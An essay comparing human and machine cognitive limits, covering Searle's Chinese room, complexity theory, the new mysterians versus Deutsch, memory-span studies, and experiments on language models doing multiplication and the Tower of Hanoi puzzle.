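The philosopher John Searle based a thought experiment on this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the characters to the rules by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or his answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, whether a man or a computer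 runs it.

Searle's critics mostly agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. According to the "systems reply", the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work entirely in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. Some critics respond that his brain would then support a second mind that understands Chinese, much as one computer can run two programs. Others suggest putting the program in a robot, whose cameras and movement would connect its symbols to the world. Searle replied that the cameras would only send the man more symbols.

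If Searle is right, nothing in the room understands Chinese, and if the systems reply is right, something does, but it isn't the man. Either way, being able to carry out a program for a task doesn't give a person, including the clerk, the understanding that the task would normally require. Universality shows that a person with a program and enough paper could produce the same results, which is a weaker claim than that the person had the capacity all along.

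The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose a clerk is carrying out a chess program by hand, and a new rule lets pawns move backward. The program's instructions are no longer reliable, and she has only her own understanding of chess to guide her. An accountant who knows why long multiplication works, however, could adapt it to a different number base. By this test, Chomsky's case is stronger for the calculator than for the chess program.

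### Between possible and practical

It makes little sense to treat seven minutes of multiplication and 10^106 years of chess as equally possible. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, offers a standard stricter than "possible" but looser than "practical". Aaronson compares the gaps involved to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

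The theory concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² (polynomial growth), and inefficient if it grows like 2^*n* (exponential growth). The table shows both kinds of growth for a clerk who does one step a second and a computer that does a billion.

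| Size *n* | Clerk, *n*² steps | Clerk, 2^*n* steps | Computer, 2^*n* steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 minutes | 12 days | 0.001 seconds |
| 50 | 42 minutes | 36 million years | 13 days |
| 100 | 3 hours | 4 × 10^22 years | 4 × 10^13 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 × 10^293 years | 3 × 10^284 years |

The computer is a billion times faster than the clerk, so with a method that takes *n*² steps, it can handle problems about 32,000 times as large in the same time. With a method that takes 2^*n* steps, the extra speed raises the largest *n* it can handle by only about 30.

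We could therefore say that a system has a capacity only if it has an efficient method, which restores some of the distinctions that unlimited time erased. Aaronson recounts a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel considered the problem of finding a proof of at most *n* symbols. Trying every string takes about 2^*n* attempts, which is hopeless even for *n* = 1,000. But Gödel saw that if a machine could find the proof in about *n* or *n*² steps, it could replace mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions. Whether such a fast method exists is essentially the unsolved problem known as P versus NP, and almost all experts assume that it doesn't. If they are right, being able to check proofs does not give anyone an efficient way of finding them.

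Strictly speaking, the standard doesn't apply to ordinary chess, which is always played on an eight-by-eight board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in a version of chess on *n*-by-*n* boards takes exponential time. This supports the view that neither people nor programs have the capacity for perfect chess.

The standard still doesn't separate people from ordinary programs. The computer in the table is a billion times faster than the clerk at every size, but a constant factor doesn't change how the number of steps grows, so any method that is efficient for the computer is also efficient for a clerk with paper. Aaronson notes, however, that a quantum computer could efficiently solve some problems for which nobody knows an efficient method on an ordinary computer. Factoring large numbers is the best-known example. If no such method exists, a quantum computer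 would exceed a person with paper in a way that is neither trivial nor just a matter of speed.

Efficiency in this sense is also a poor guide to what anyone can do. The school method for multiplying two numbers of a million digits each counts as efficient, but a person doing one step a second would take longer than recorded history to finish. Aaronson acknowledges that a method taking *n*^10,000 steps would be useless despite being polynomial. He defends the standard because polynomial methods have usually turned out to be practical and exponential ones impractical. That defense is reasonable for computers, but less so for people working at that speed.

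There is a more basic reason not to remove every limit. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that limits on time, computation and communication give structure to the problems human minds have to solve. He uses these limits to explain features we associate with human intelligence, including rapid learning, breaking problems into parts, and building up knowledge over generations. A chess grandmaster, for example, is impressive partly because she can pick out a few moves worth considering, but someone with 10^106 years to spare would not need that skill.

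Not every limit is essential, however. People can develop a skill because time is short and keep it when they have more. An accountant with a free afternoon is as good at arithmetic as she was during a busy morning, and probably makes fewer mistakes. Griffiths's argument counts against imagining a person with endless time, but not against giving someone another hour and a pad of paper.

### Letting a transformer write things down

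The same analysis applies to programs. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. A model with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of processing before it produces the next word, however long the question is. Each round can process the whole text at once, but some problems need more sequential steps as the question gets longer.

Suppose a question lists 1,000 rearrangements of five cups and asks where each cup ends up. With paper, a person can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement. Another method is to combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. Doubling the list adds one more round, so for a long enough list this method needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can provide.

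Millière and Rathkopf say that transformers cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass, citing a 2024 paper by the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. The paper proves that a single pass can do no more than a certain kind of shallow circuit can, assuming that the numbers inside the network have limited precision. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that such circuits can't handle arbitrarily long lists of cup rearrangements.

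If the model writes out intermediate steps, each word becomes input for the next pass, so the amount of processing is no longer fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the benefit depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve problems like the one with the cups. If it may grow as any fixed power of the length, then transformers, with a small change to the standard design, can solve exactly the problems that have efficient methods. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model can also solve the cup problem by repeating some of its layers instead of writing out steps, provided that the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the length.

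Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who can't solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. The comparison seems fair, because the intermediate text begins blank and the model fills it using its own procedure. Having to answer immediately is therefore an incidental limit for the model, as lacking paper is for a person. A code interpreter is different because it comes with a method of multiplication built in. Millière and Rathkopf also cite evidence from inside the networks that models use the intermediate steps to produce an answer.

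These theorems have the same weakness as the distinction between polynomial and exponential time, because they concern what happens as questions grow without limit. If each round of pairing took three layers, a 100-layer network could in theory handle a list of billions of rearrangements, far more than anyone would give it. The limit on layers matters more for problems with no known shortcut. For example, there is no general way to predict the thousandth step of an arbitrary Turing machine without working through the first 999. Real models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so they would run out of room in a long enough calculation.

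The negative results apply to every transformer of the relevant kind, however it was trained. The positive results show only that some setting of the network's weights would work, and training may not find it. A model with enough memory could still lose its place or misapply a rule, as a clerk could. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much extra steps help an actual model or person.

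## Whether human thought has limits of its own

A person who carries out a program by hand gets its results but may not understand them. Turing's result therefore does not rule out a mind that exceeds the human mind in kind, able to understand things no person could even with unlimited time and paper. Whether such a mind is possible depends largely on what the human mind is like, which philosophers debated long before language models existed.

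### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems and mysteries. A problem is one that human minds are equipped to solve. How heredity works was a problem, and biologists solved it once they knew the structure of DNA. A mystery also has an answer, perhaps an ordinary one, but human minds aren't built to reach it.

What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, says that no amount of training gets rats through a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, because they lack the concept. He adds that ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that are a mystery to humans, who can sometimes match them only with sophisticated instruments. So he doesn't count instruments as part of human capacity, which lets him call the ant superior to humans even though humans have compasses.

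Chomsky considers the existence of human mysteries a truism of biology. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Without such constraints, it would become a shapeless creature moulded by the accidents of its surroundings. He thinks minds are constrained in the same way. Children learn a grammar from limited evidence because they are disposed to consider only some of the possible grammars. Similarly, a "science-forming faculty" makes some theories easy to think of and puts others out of reach.

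The argument does show that fast learning requires a bias. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and gives equal weight to every rule that fits has no reason to expect 8. But a bias can make a conclusion unlikely without ruling it out. A learner who tries simple rules first may still reach a complicated one when the simple ones fail. The comparison with wings supports a permanent limit only if there are ideas the mind can't form, and the biology doesn't show that there are.

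### Bounded and closed minds

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) called a mind epistemically bounded if its organisation significantly constrains what it can believe, and he thought every mind must be bounded. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets out his reasoning. Anything that learns or believes, unlike a brick, must have some relevant internal structure, and Fodor found it hard to see how that structure could fail to restrict its beliefs. He also held that all basic concepts are innate, even "proton", and that people form others only by combining these. On this view, nothing guarantees that the combinations include the concepts needed for a true science.

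Fodor's argument applies to programs as much as to people. If it is right, programs and people could each exceed the other in kind on different questions, and no mind would rank above all others.

The philosopher Colin McGinn went further and named some of the mysteries. He defined a type of mind as "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp that property (McGinn 1989, quoted in Vlerick and Boudry 2017, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*). His main example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. McGinn conjectured that people understand things by breaking them into elements and finding the laws by which these combine, as with particles in physics or words in a sentence, and that consciousness doesn't fit this pattern. Vlerick replies that statistical sciences such as epidemiology don't seem to fit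 it either, yet people practise them.

Opponents call these philosophers the "new mysterians". In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) protests that neither he nor Chomsky meant anything mystical. In his view, the answers are natural, and the obstacle to finding them is in the human mind.

### People as universal explainers

Deutsch takes the opposite view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reproduces the central passage. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the trouble is only speed or memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no automation could remedy it, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch likens to an appeal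 to the supernatural. He concludes that people can explain anything that can be explained.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he adds that people could always catch up in speed and memory. If someone built a computer that thought faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He also guesses that a true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us, so it would not differ from people in kind.

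The second half of the dilemma skips a step. Rees suggested only that people might be unable to explain something, not that nobody could. A chimpanzee's failure to understand quantum theory doesn't make quantum theory supernatural. Deutsch needs a reason to think that people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and that there are no more thresholds above it. Turing's universal machine provides a model of such a final threshold. An adding machine can only add, but once a machine is universal, no improvement can expand the range of what it can compute.

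In reply to Deutsch, Chomsky accepts that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but says that an infinite search can still have limits. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. Likewise, people could keep producing new explanations forever and never reach some that another mind would find easy.

### From computing to explaining

Suppose a program finds an explanation that no person has thought of. Someone who carried out the program by hand would produce the text of the explanation, but might understand it no better than the man in Searle's room understands Chinese.

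One of Deutsch's critics in the online discussion says that with an endless notebook he could work out a value of the Ackermann function, whose values soon become too large to write out in practice, and still not grasp the result. Another says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why he was doing it. If he had forgotten a rule, he could not have worked it out again. Being able to work out a forgotten rule is a useful test of understanding because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels. However, the same critic thinks he could have followed the subject by early high school, so growing up and going to school removed this particular obstacle.

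The Conscious Entities blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015) makes a related objection. A computer could in theory simulate any object atom by atom, but a description of atoms doesn't include what makes something a vehicle or a game, because that depends on purposes.

Deutsch thinks that explaining takes more than computing. Deutsch (2019) argues that learning by imitation requires guessing what another person is trying to do. Adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses cannot supply a new one, so creativity and criticism are also needed. His position therefore combines two claims, that people can run any program and that they can come up with any explanation, and Turing's result supports only the first.

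The second claim is trivially true if time is unlimited, since the exhaustive search that finds every proof would also find every explanation. When time is limited, a lot depends on the order in which a mind tries ideas. Two minds with the same speed and memory could try them in different orders, and one might reach in an afternoon what would take the other longer than the age of the universe. Unlimited speed and memory would hide this difference, but it is the kind we would expect from Chomsky's argument from biology.

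Deutsch could reply that people don't have to discover an explanation themselves if they can learn it from whoever did. Teachers divide hard theories into steps, and mathematicians give a complicated structure a name so they can think about it as one thing. We don't know whether every explanation can be taught this way. As one of the critics points out, no human could think of an example of something humans can't think of, so our failure to notice any exceptions proves little.

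### Instruments, notation and colleagues

Vlerick agrees that biology constrains human thought but denies that this necessarily puts anything beyond our understanding. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One uses numerical coordinates, and the other divides space into frames, then divides each frame into smaller ones. Each may be unable to think the way the other does, yet both can pick out the same point as precisely as they like. Similarly, people might lack an alien's theory of something but have a different theory of the same facts.

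Vlerick also objects that arguments for closure consider only the unaided mind. McGinn had compared the problems we have no hope of solving to flying, which he said people shouldn't attempt. Vlerick replies that people do fly, in airplanes. Kant argued that people could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein, with the help of mathematics and other people's work, produced a theory in which they are neither.

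Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing two meanings of "closed". People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they might have the theory but never find it intuitive. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is easy to grasp but false, while quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions and physicists still find it bewildering. McGinn's evidence about consciousness is mostly that it is bewildering to think about, which doesn't show that a true theory is out of reach.

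Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Hardly anyone can picture one, but its edges are easy to count. Joining the corners of two squares makes a cube, and joining the corners of two cubes in the same way makes a tesseract. The two cubes have 12 edges each, and joining their corners adds eight more, so a tesseract has 32.

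Boudry and colleagues expect any limits on human knowledge to resemble a swamp rather than a wall. Progress would take more and more effort but would never have to stop. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that a species adapted to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since then.

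This is a strong reply to anyone who infers a permanent limit from the weakness of the unaided brain. It is less useful for comparing people with programs, because the aids differ so much. A person who invents a notation has done the work herself, whereas a compass or an ultraviolet detector gives her new information. Collaborators contribute their own thinking, and Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson. They also count computers as aids. If that includes every program, then even a program that outdid all human scientists would be a human tool, and nothing people built could ever exceed them.

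The aids to thought that people invent may share people's limits. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) calls human language "horribly limited" and asks whether mathematics is limited too, since people ultimately formulate it in language.

Boudry and colleagues want the mysterians to prove that no possible combination of aids, including aids nobody has invented yet, would bring us closer to solving a supposed mystery. It is fair to ask this of McGinn, who says that a particular question will never be answered. Fodor and Chomsky say only that some mysteries exist, without claiming to know which. Vlerick accepts that they could be right.

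### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could be superhuman. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. One of his examples is a simulated human brain running 10,000 times as fast as a real one, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds organised so that together they far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom explains quality by comparing people with other animals, since differences in speed and numbers alone don't explain why chimpanzees fall short of us.

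Speed clearly gives no advantage once time is unlimited, and neither do numbers, since one person could do everyone's work in turn. Quality still can, because extra time and blank paper only let a person go on thinking in the way she already does. The difference in quality would seem to disappear if she were given the superintelligence's program and allowed to carry it out on paper. Quality is therefore a difference in what two systems would achieve with plenty of time and blank memory if neither were given the other's program.

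To rule this out, Deutsch has to claim that all universal explainers have the same reach. Bostrom partly agrees. He says each of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so all three can achieve the same things indirectly, although what they can do directly may differ greatly. Teaching may also narrow some differences in quality, as when grandmasters learn new concepts from a chess program.

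### Setting aside the human yardstick

In the position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that AI research should stop using people as the standard. They say humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and seem general only because we can't see our blind spots. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better.

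Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this view. They said the brain is general in Turing's sense, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite.

That is true, but it is also true of every machine. There are about 8.8 trillion strings of 43 zeros and ones, so recording a yes or a no for each takes 8.8 trillion bits. The language model Llama-3.1-405B contains about 6.5 trillion bits, if each of its numbers takes 16, so it could represent only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of answers. The sliver argument therefore doesn't show that people are more specialised than programs. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning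 method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. But most possible problems have no pattern, and a method could still be very general across the ones that do.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is a sensible measure, but speed could be counted in hours, examples or energy, and a program might be faster than a person by one count and slower by another. Half of the definition also still depends on comparison with people. Goldfeder and colleagues do not claim that people could never understand what such a system had learned, so their proposal would not settle the dispute between Chomsky and Deutsch.

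### What would count as evidence

Either side is difficult to test conclusively. People might master any number of explanations and there might still be one they can't, and they might eventually succeed at something no matter how long they have failed at it. An unsolved problem is also poor evidence of a human limit, because it might be equally hard for any other mind.

The best evidence for a limit would be a rule that a program learned but people never could, whatever practice, notation and teaching they had, as with the rats in the maze. In science, a program might produce reliable predictions and the reasoning behind them, while generations of experts could follow each step but never restore a missing one or apply the theory to a new case. If experts usually came to understand such discoveries, that would count in favour of Deutsch's view. Kant's mistake about space and time also counts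 in its favour, because it was a definite claim about what people could not conceive.

Chomsky (2020) says we should push against our limits while trying to discover them by experiment. The linguist Andrea Moro's work on invented languages may be an example. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* says Moro's experiments proved that some languages are impossible for the brain. In one experiment, published by Musso, Moro and colleagues in 2003, German speakers learned some real rules of Italian or Japanese and some invented rules that no human language uses. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, increased as they learned the real rules but not the invented ones. This suggests that one faculty, language, is restricted, but people might still be able to learn the invented rules by treating them as puzzles.

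The history of science doesn't settle the matter, because the two sides interpret it differently. Newton thought it absurd that gravity should act across empty space, but his theory worked, and later physicists stopped worrying about it. Chomsky takes this as evidence of a limit. He says scientists gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. Boudry and colleagues emphasise that ideas which once seemed absurd, such as a moving Earth, can come to feel natural. They report that experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. If understanding means anticipating results, those experts have some of it. Chomsky uses Galileo's stricter standard, by which a theory is intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a device that works the same way.

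Measuring how people improve with help may distinguish an obstacle that slows them from one that stops them. If their results keep improving, however slowly, as they get more time, paper and teaching, the obstacle looks like a resource limit. If their results level off while another system with similar help continues to improve, lack of time is no longer a good explanation.

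## Arithmetic and long procedures: experiments that vary time and memory

Multiplication suits this kind of measurement because an experimenter can vary how much time or memory people have without changing the problem. Most adults can work out 4,786 × 3,925 with pencil and paper, but very few can do it in their heads. Long multiplication takes 16 single-digit products either way. Without paper, a person also has to remember about 20 digits: the eight in the question, the row she is working on, and a running total that ends up as 18,785,050.

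### How many digits people can hold

Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Cowan (2001) argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* that seven overstates short-term memory capacity, because people silently repeat the digits and combine them into chunks. A chunk is a group remembered as one item, as 1066 is for anyone who learned English history. When experimenters prevented repetition and grouping, people typically held three to five items.

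This limit seems to affect mental arithmetic. In experiments reported in *The Role of Short-Term Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic* (1978), the psychologist Graham Hitch read out sums such as 325 + 46, and people made more mistakes when they had to keep a partial result in mind longer before writing it down. They could do each step but forgot what they had already worked out.

Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, tested whether practice could increase memory span. Their subject, S.F., was a student of average memory and intelligence. For about an hour a day, three to five days a week, he listened to random digits at one per second and repeated them. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. After more than 230 hours of practice, his span had risen from 7 digits to 79.

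S.F.'s score rose elevenfold, but the capacity that the test is supposed to measure hardly changed. He was a keen runner, and he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. He used ages and dates for digits that made no sense as times, and he combined these groups into larger ones. Almost all his basic groups contained only three or four digits, and when the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six.

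Expert calculators also rely on practised methods. Competitors at the Mental Calculation World Cup multiply pairs of eight-digit numbers and write down only the answer, and the best take less than a minute for each pair. Pesenti and colleagues (2001), in *Mental Calculation in a Prodigy*, scanned the brain of the German calculator Rüdiger Gamm while he calculated. He used areas associated with long-term memory that non-experts doing arithmetic did not use, which suggests he stored partial results there. Shakuntala Devi's feat, the most famous, is harder to believe. Guinness World Records lists her as multiplying two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds in 1980. The school method would need 169 single-digit products, or six a second, and Steven Smith, who wrote a history of mental calculators, called the time unbelievable.

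S.F. got past the limit by learning a new method through practice, while an accountant with paper to write on can get past it using a method she already knows.

### Language models without paper

A language model does the equivalent of mental arithmetic when it has to give the answer at once. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models it tested solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but that even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones. So the models can multiply longer numbers than most people can in their heads, but they also fail when the numbers are a few digits longer.

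The models' mistakes look different from those of a person who has lost track. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models nearly 17,000 problems, with almost no room to write anything but the answer. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit multiplications right but only 2.6% of three-digit ones. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was usually close, missing by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, against about 44% by chance. A person who estimates 47 × 83 as "about 4,000" also gets close, but doesn't know whether the tens digit is odd. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the network tracks parity more reliably than the digit itself. They found the effect only weakly in other Qwen models and not at all in Llama or Gemma, so it doesn't describe language models in general.

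In 2023 some researchers took models' failures at multiplication as a sign of a deep limit. *Faith and Fate*, by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, proves that if a model doing long multiplication has a fixed chance of getting each row wrong, and adds the rows perfectly, its chance of a wrong answer approaches 100% as the number of rows grows. This is because wrong rows rarely add up to the right total. A model that gets one row in 50 wrong will get every row right 94% of the time with three rows, 67% with 20, and 2% with 200.

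The proof is sound, but it assumes that the model does not check its work. It applies just as well to a human clerk who makes occasional slips, but she can check her work, and nobody would say that she cannot multiply.

### Teaching a network to multiply

A small network can nevertheless fail because it has no working method at all. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained networks with only two layers to multiply four-digit numbers and give the answer directly, starting with the units digit. They used the same design each time and varied the training:

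- With ordinary training on about 80,000 questions and answers, the network got fewer than 1% of products right.
- For a second network, the training examples at first included written working. The experimenters deleted a little more of it in each round until only the question and answer remained. This network got 100% right on new problems.
- A third network never saw written working, but an extra training signal rewarded it for predicting the running total behind each digit of the answer. It got 99% right.

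The first network learned the digits at either end of the answer but never the middle ones. A middle digit depends on many products. The thousands digit, for example, depends on four of the 16 products directly and on another six through carrying. In the successful second network, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results, and the second layer retrieved the relevant ones.

All three networks had the same number of layers, and none could write down intermediate steps when answering, so a shortage of time or memory does not explain the first network's failure. Its failure was more like that of a person who had never learned long multiplication. Giving it six times as many layers did not help under ordinary training, although Bai and colleagues mention that a much larger model in another study reached 95% accuracy.

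They describe the obstacle as a "long-range dependency", meaning that a digit of the answer depends on information scattered across the question. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) replies that multiplication has no such property. Each step of the school method involves only two digits and a carry, so the difficulty comes from how the calculation is laid out. The two accounts are more compatible than the second title suggests, because working on paper keeps each step next to the previous one, while a network that has to answer at once must combine all the information without written steps.

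### Adding steps, attempts and tools

Models do arithmetic much better when they can write out their working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without a reasoning stage did very poorly at multiplication, division and powers. Their answers improved only when they could first write out long working, typically 5,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per calculation. This is good evidence that the models had a usable but very inefficient method and lacked the space to carry it out.

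Extra attempts can help a model whose method works occasionally, but they can't supply a method it lacks. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models multiplication problems in base 7, a number system that uses only the digits 0 to 6. A model with 14 billion adjustable numbers solved 14% of one set of problems at the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 99% within 32 attempts, so it probably had very little chance of solving some of them on any one attempt. A model about a tenth of the size solved none of another set, even with 32 attempts.

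A code interpreter produces an even larger gain. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models got 1% of deep circuit problems right without tools, and 88% (44 out of 50) when they could write and run code. Because the interpreter carried out the steps, the result shows that the models could specify the procedure, but not whether they could ever have carried it out alone.

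### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 this problem became the subject of a public argument over the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

In the Tower of Hanoi, all the other discs must move to the spare peg before the largest can move, and afterwards they must move again to join it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs need at least 2^*n*^ − 1 moves. Five discs need 31, eight need 255, ten need 1,023, and 20 need 1,048,575. The rules never change, so an experimenter can lengthen the task without making any single move harder.

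In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. They gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. They analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, using a simulator to check every move. Claude was almost perfect with five discs. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero with more.

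Two further results suggested that the failures were more than carelessness. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote out less of their working, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt included a complete solution method. Shojaee and colleagues argued that following a method should be much easier than discovering one, so the models must have trouble carrying out logical steps.

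Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had mostly measured limits on output. Each move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 discs but not for 13. In someone else's replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

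The token limit cannot explain the failures with eight discs, because the 255 moves required take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and stopping early would not explain an illegal move near the beginning of the list. DeepSeek-R1 also still failed when they made it always pick its most probable next token, so random choice of tokens was not the main cause.

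Shojaee and colleagues were less impressed by the short program. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are standard programming exercises, so a model may have reproduced one from its training text. They compared this to a student using software in a calculus exam. The comparison is fair, but their own test doesn't isolate understanding either. Someone who understands the puzzle could still make a mistake while dictating 255 moves without any discs to look at. They didn't test people, so we don't know how often that would happen.

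The dispute also covered a second puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues had given the models a score of zero on these unsolvable cases. They removed the cases but said their conclusion stood, because the models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

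Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so that no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently at about eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving discs back and forth without making progress. In the river-crossing puzzle, the model took 100 pairs across with a four-person boat in up to 200 correct moves, so long answers were not a problem in themselves. It had most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

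Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the failure with eight discs was partly a limit of reasoning. That is possible, but asking for a few moves at a time does not stop errors from adding up, and a single mistake still spoiled the whole solution.

### Small errors and a million moves

In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a low error rate can make performance appear to collapse suddenly. A system that gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the number of discs, would solve the puzzle with five discs 73% of the time, with eight discs 8% of the time, and with ten discs about once in 29,000 tries.

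Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation does not fit real models well, because a model's errors are not independent. They propose instead that small inaccuracies accumulate as a network processes many similar tokens, and cause a mistake once they pass a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

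1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* is a measure of the noise. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. They tested the general formula on about 200,000 prompts from eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. It fitted most of the results closely but failed on one task. Raju and Netrapalli present this as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. A good fit doesn't prove that they have found the mechanism, but it does show that a steep fall in accuracy doesn't require a separate explanation.

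If the failures come from small errors that accumulate, a system that keeps each step short and corrects mistakes as it goes should get much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built such a system, MAKER, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and tested it on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no long reasoning before it answers. Each request contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return one move and the resulting position. A separate program then put the new position into the next request.

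For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Voting made this possible. The model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so without voting it would have made about 1,000 mistakes over the million moves. With a three-vote lead, the chance that a wrong answer wins is about (0.001/0.999)³, or one in a billion, if the errors are independent and the wrong votes all go to the same move. That gives about a 99.9% chance of getting all million moves right.

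Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added discs. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model got no step wrong both times. If it had been unable to handle certain positions, it should have failed on them repeatedly. The errors look more like slips, although one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

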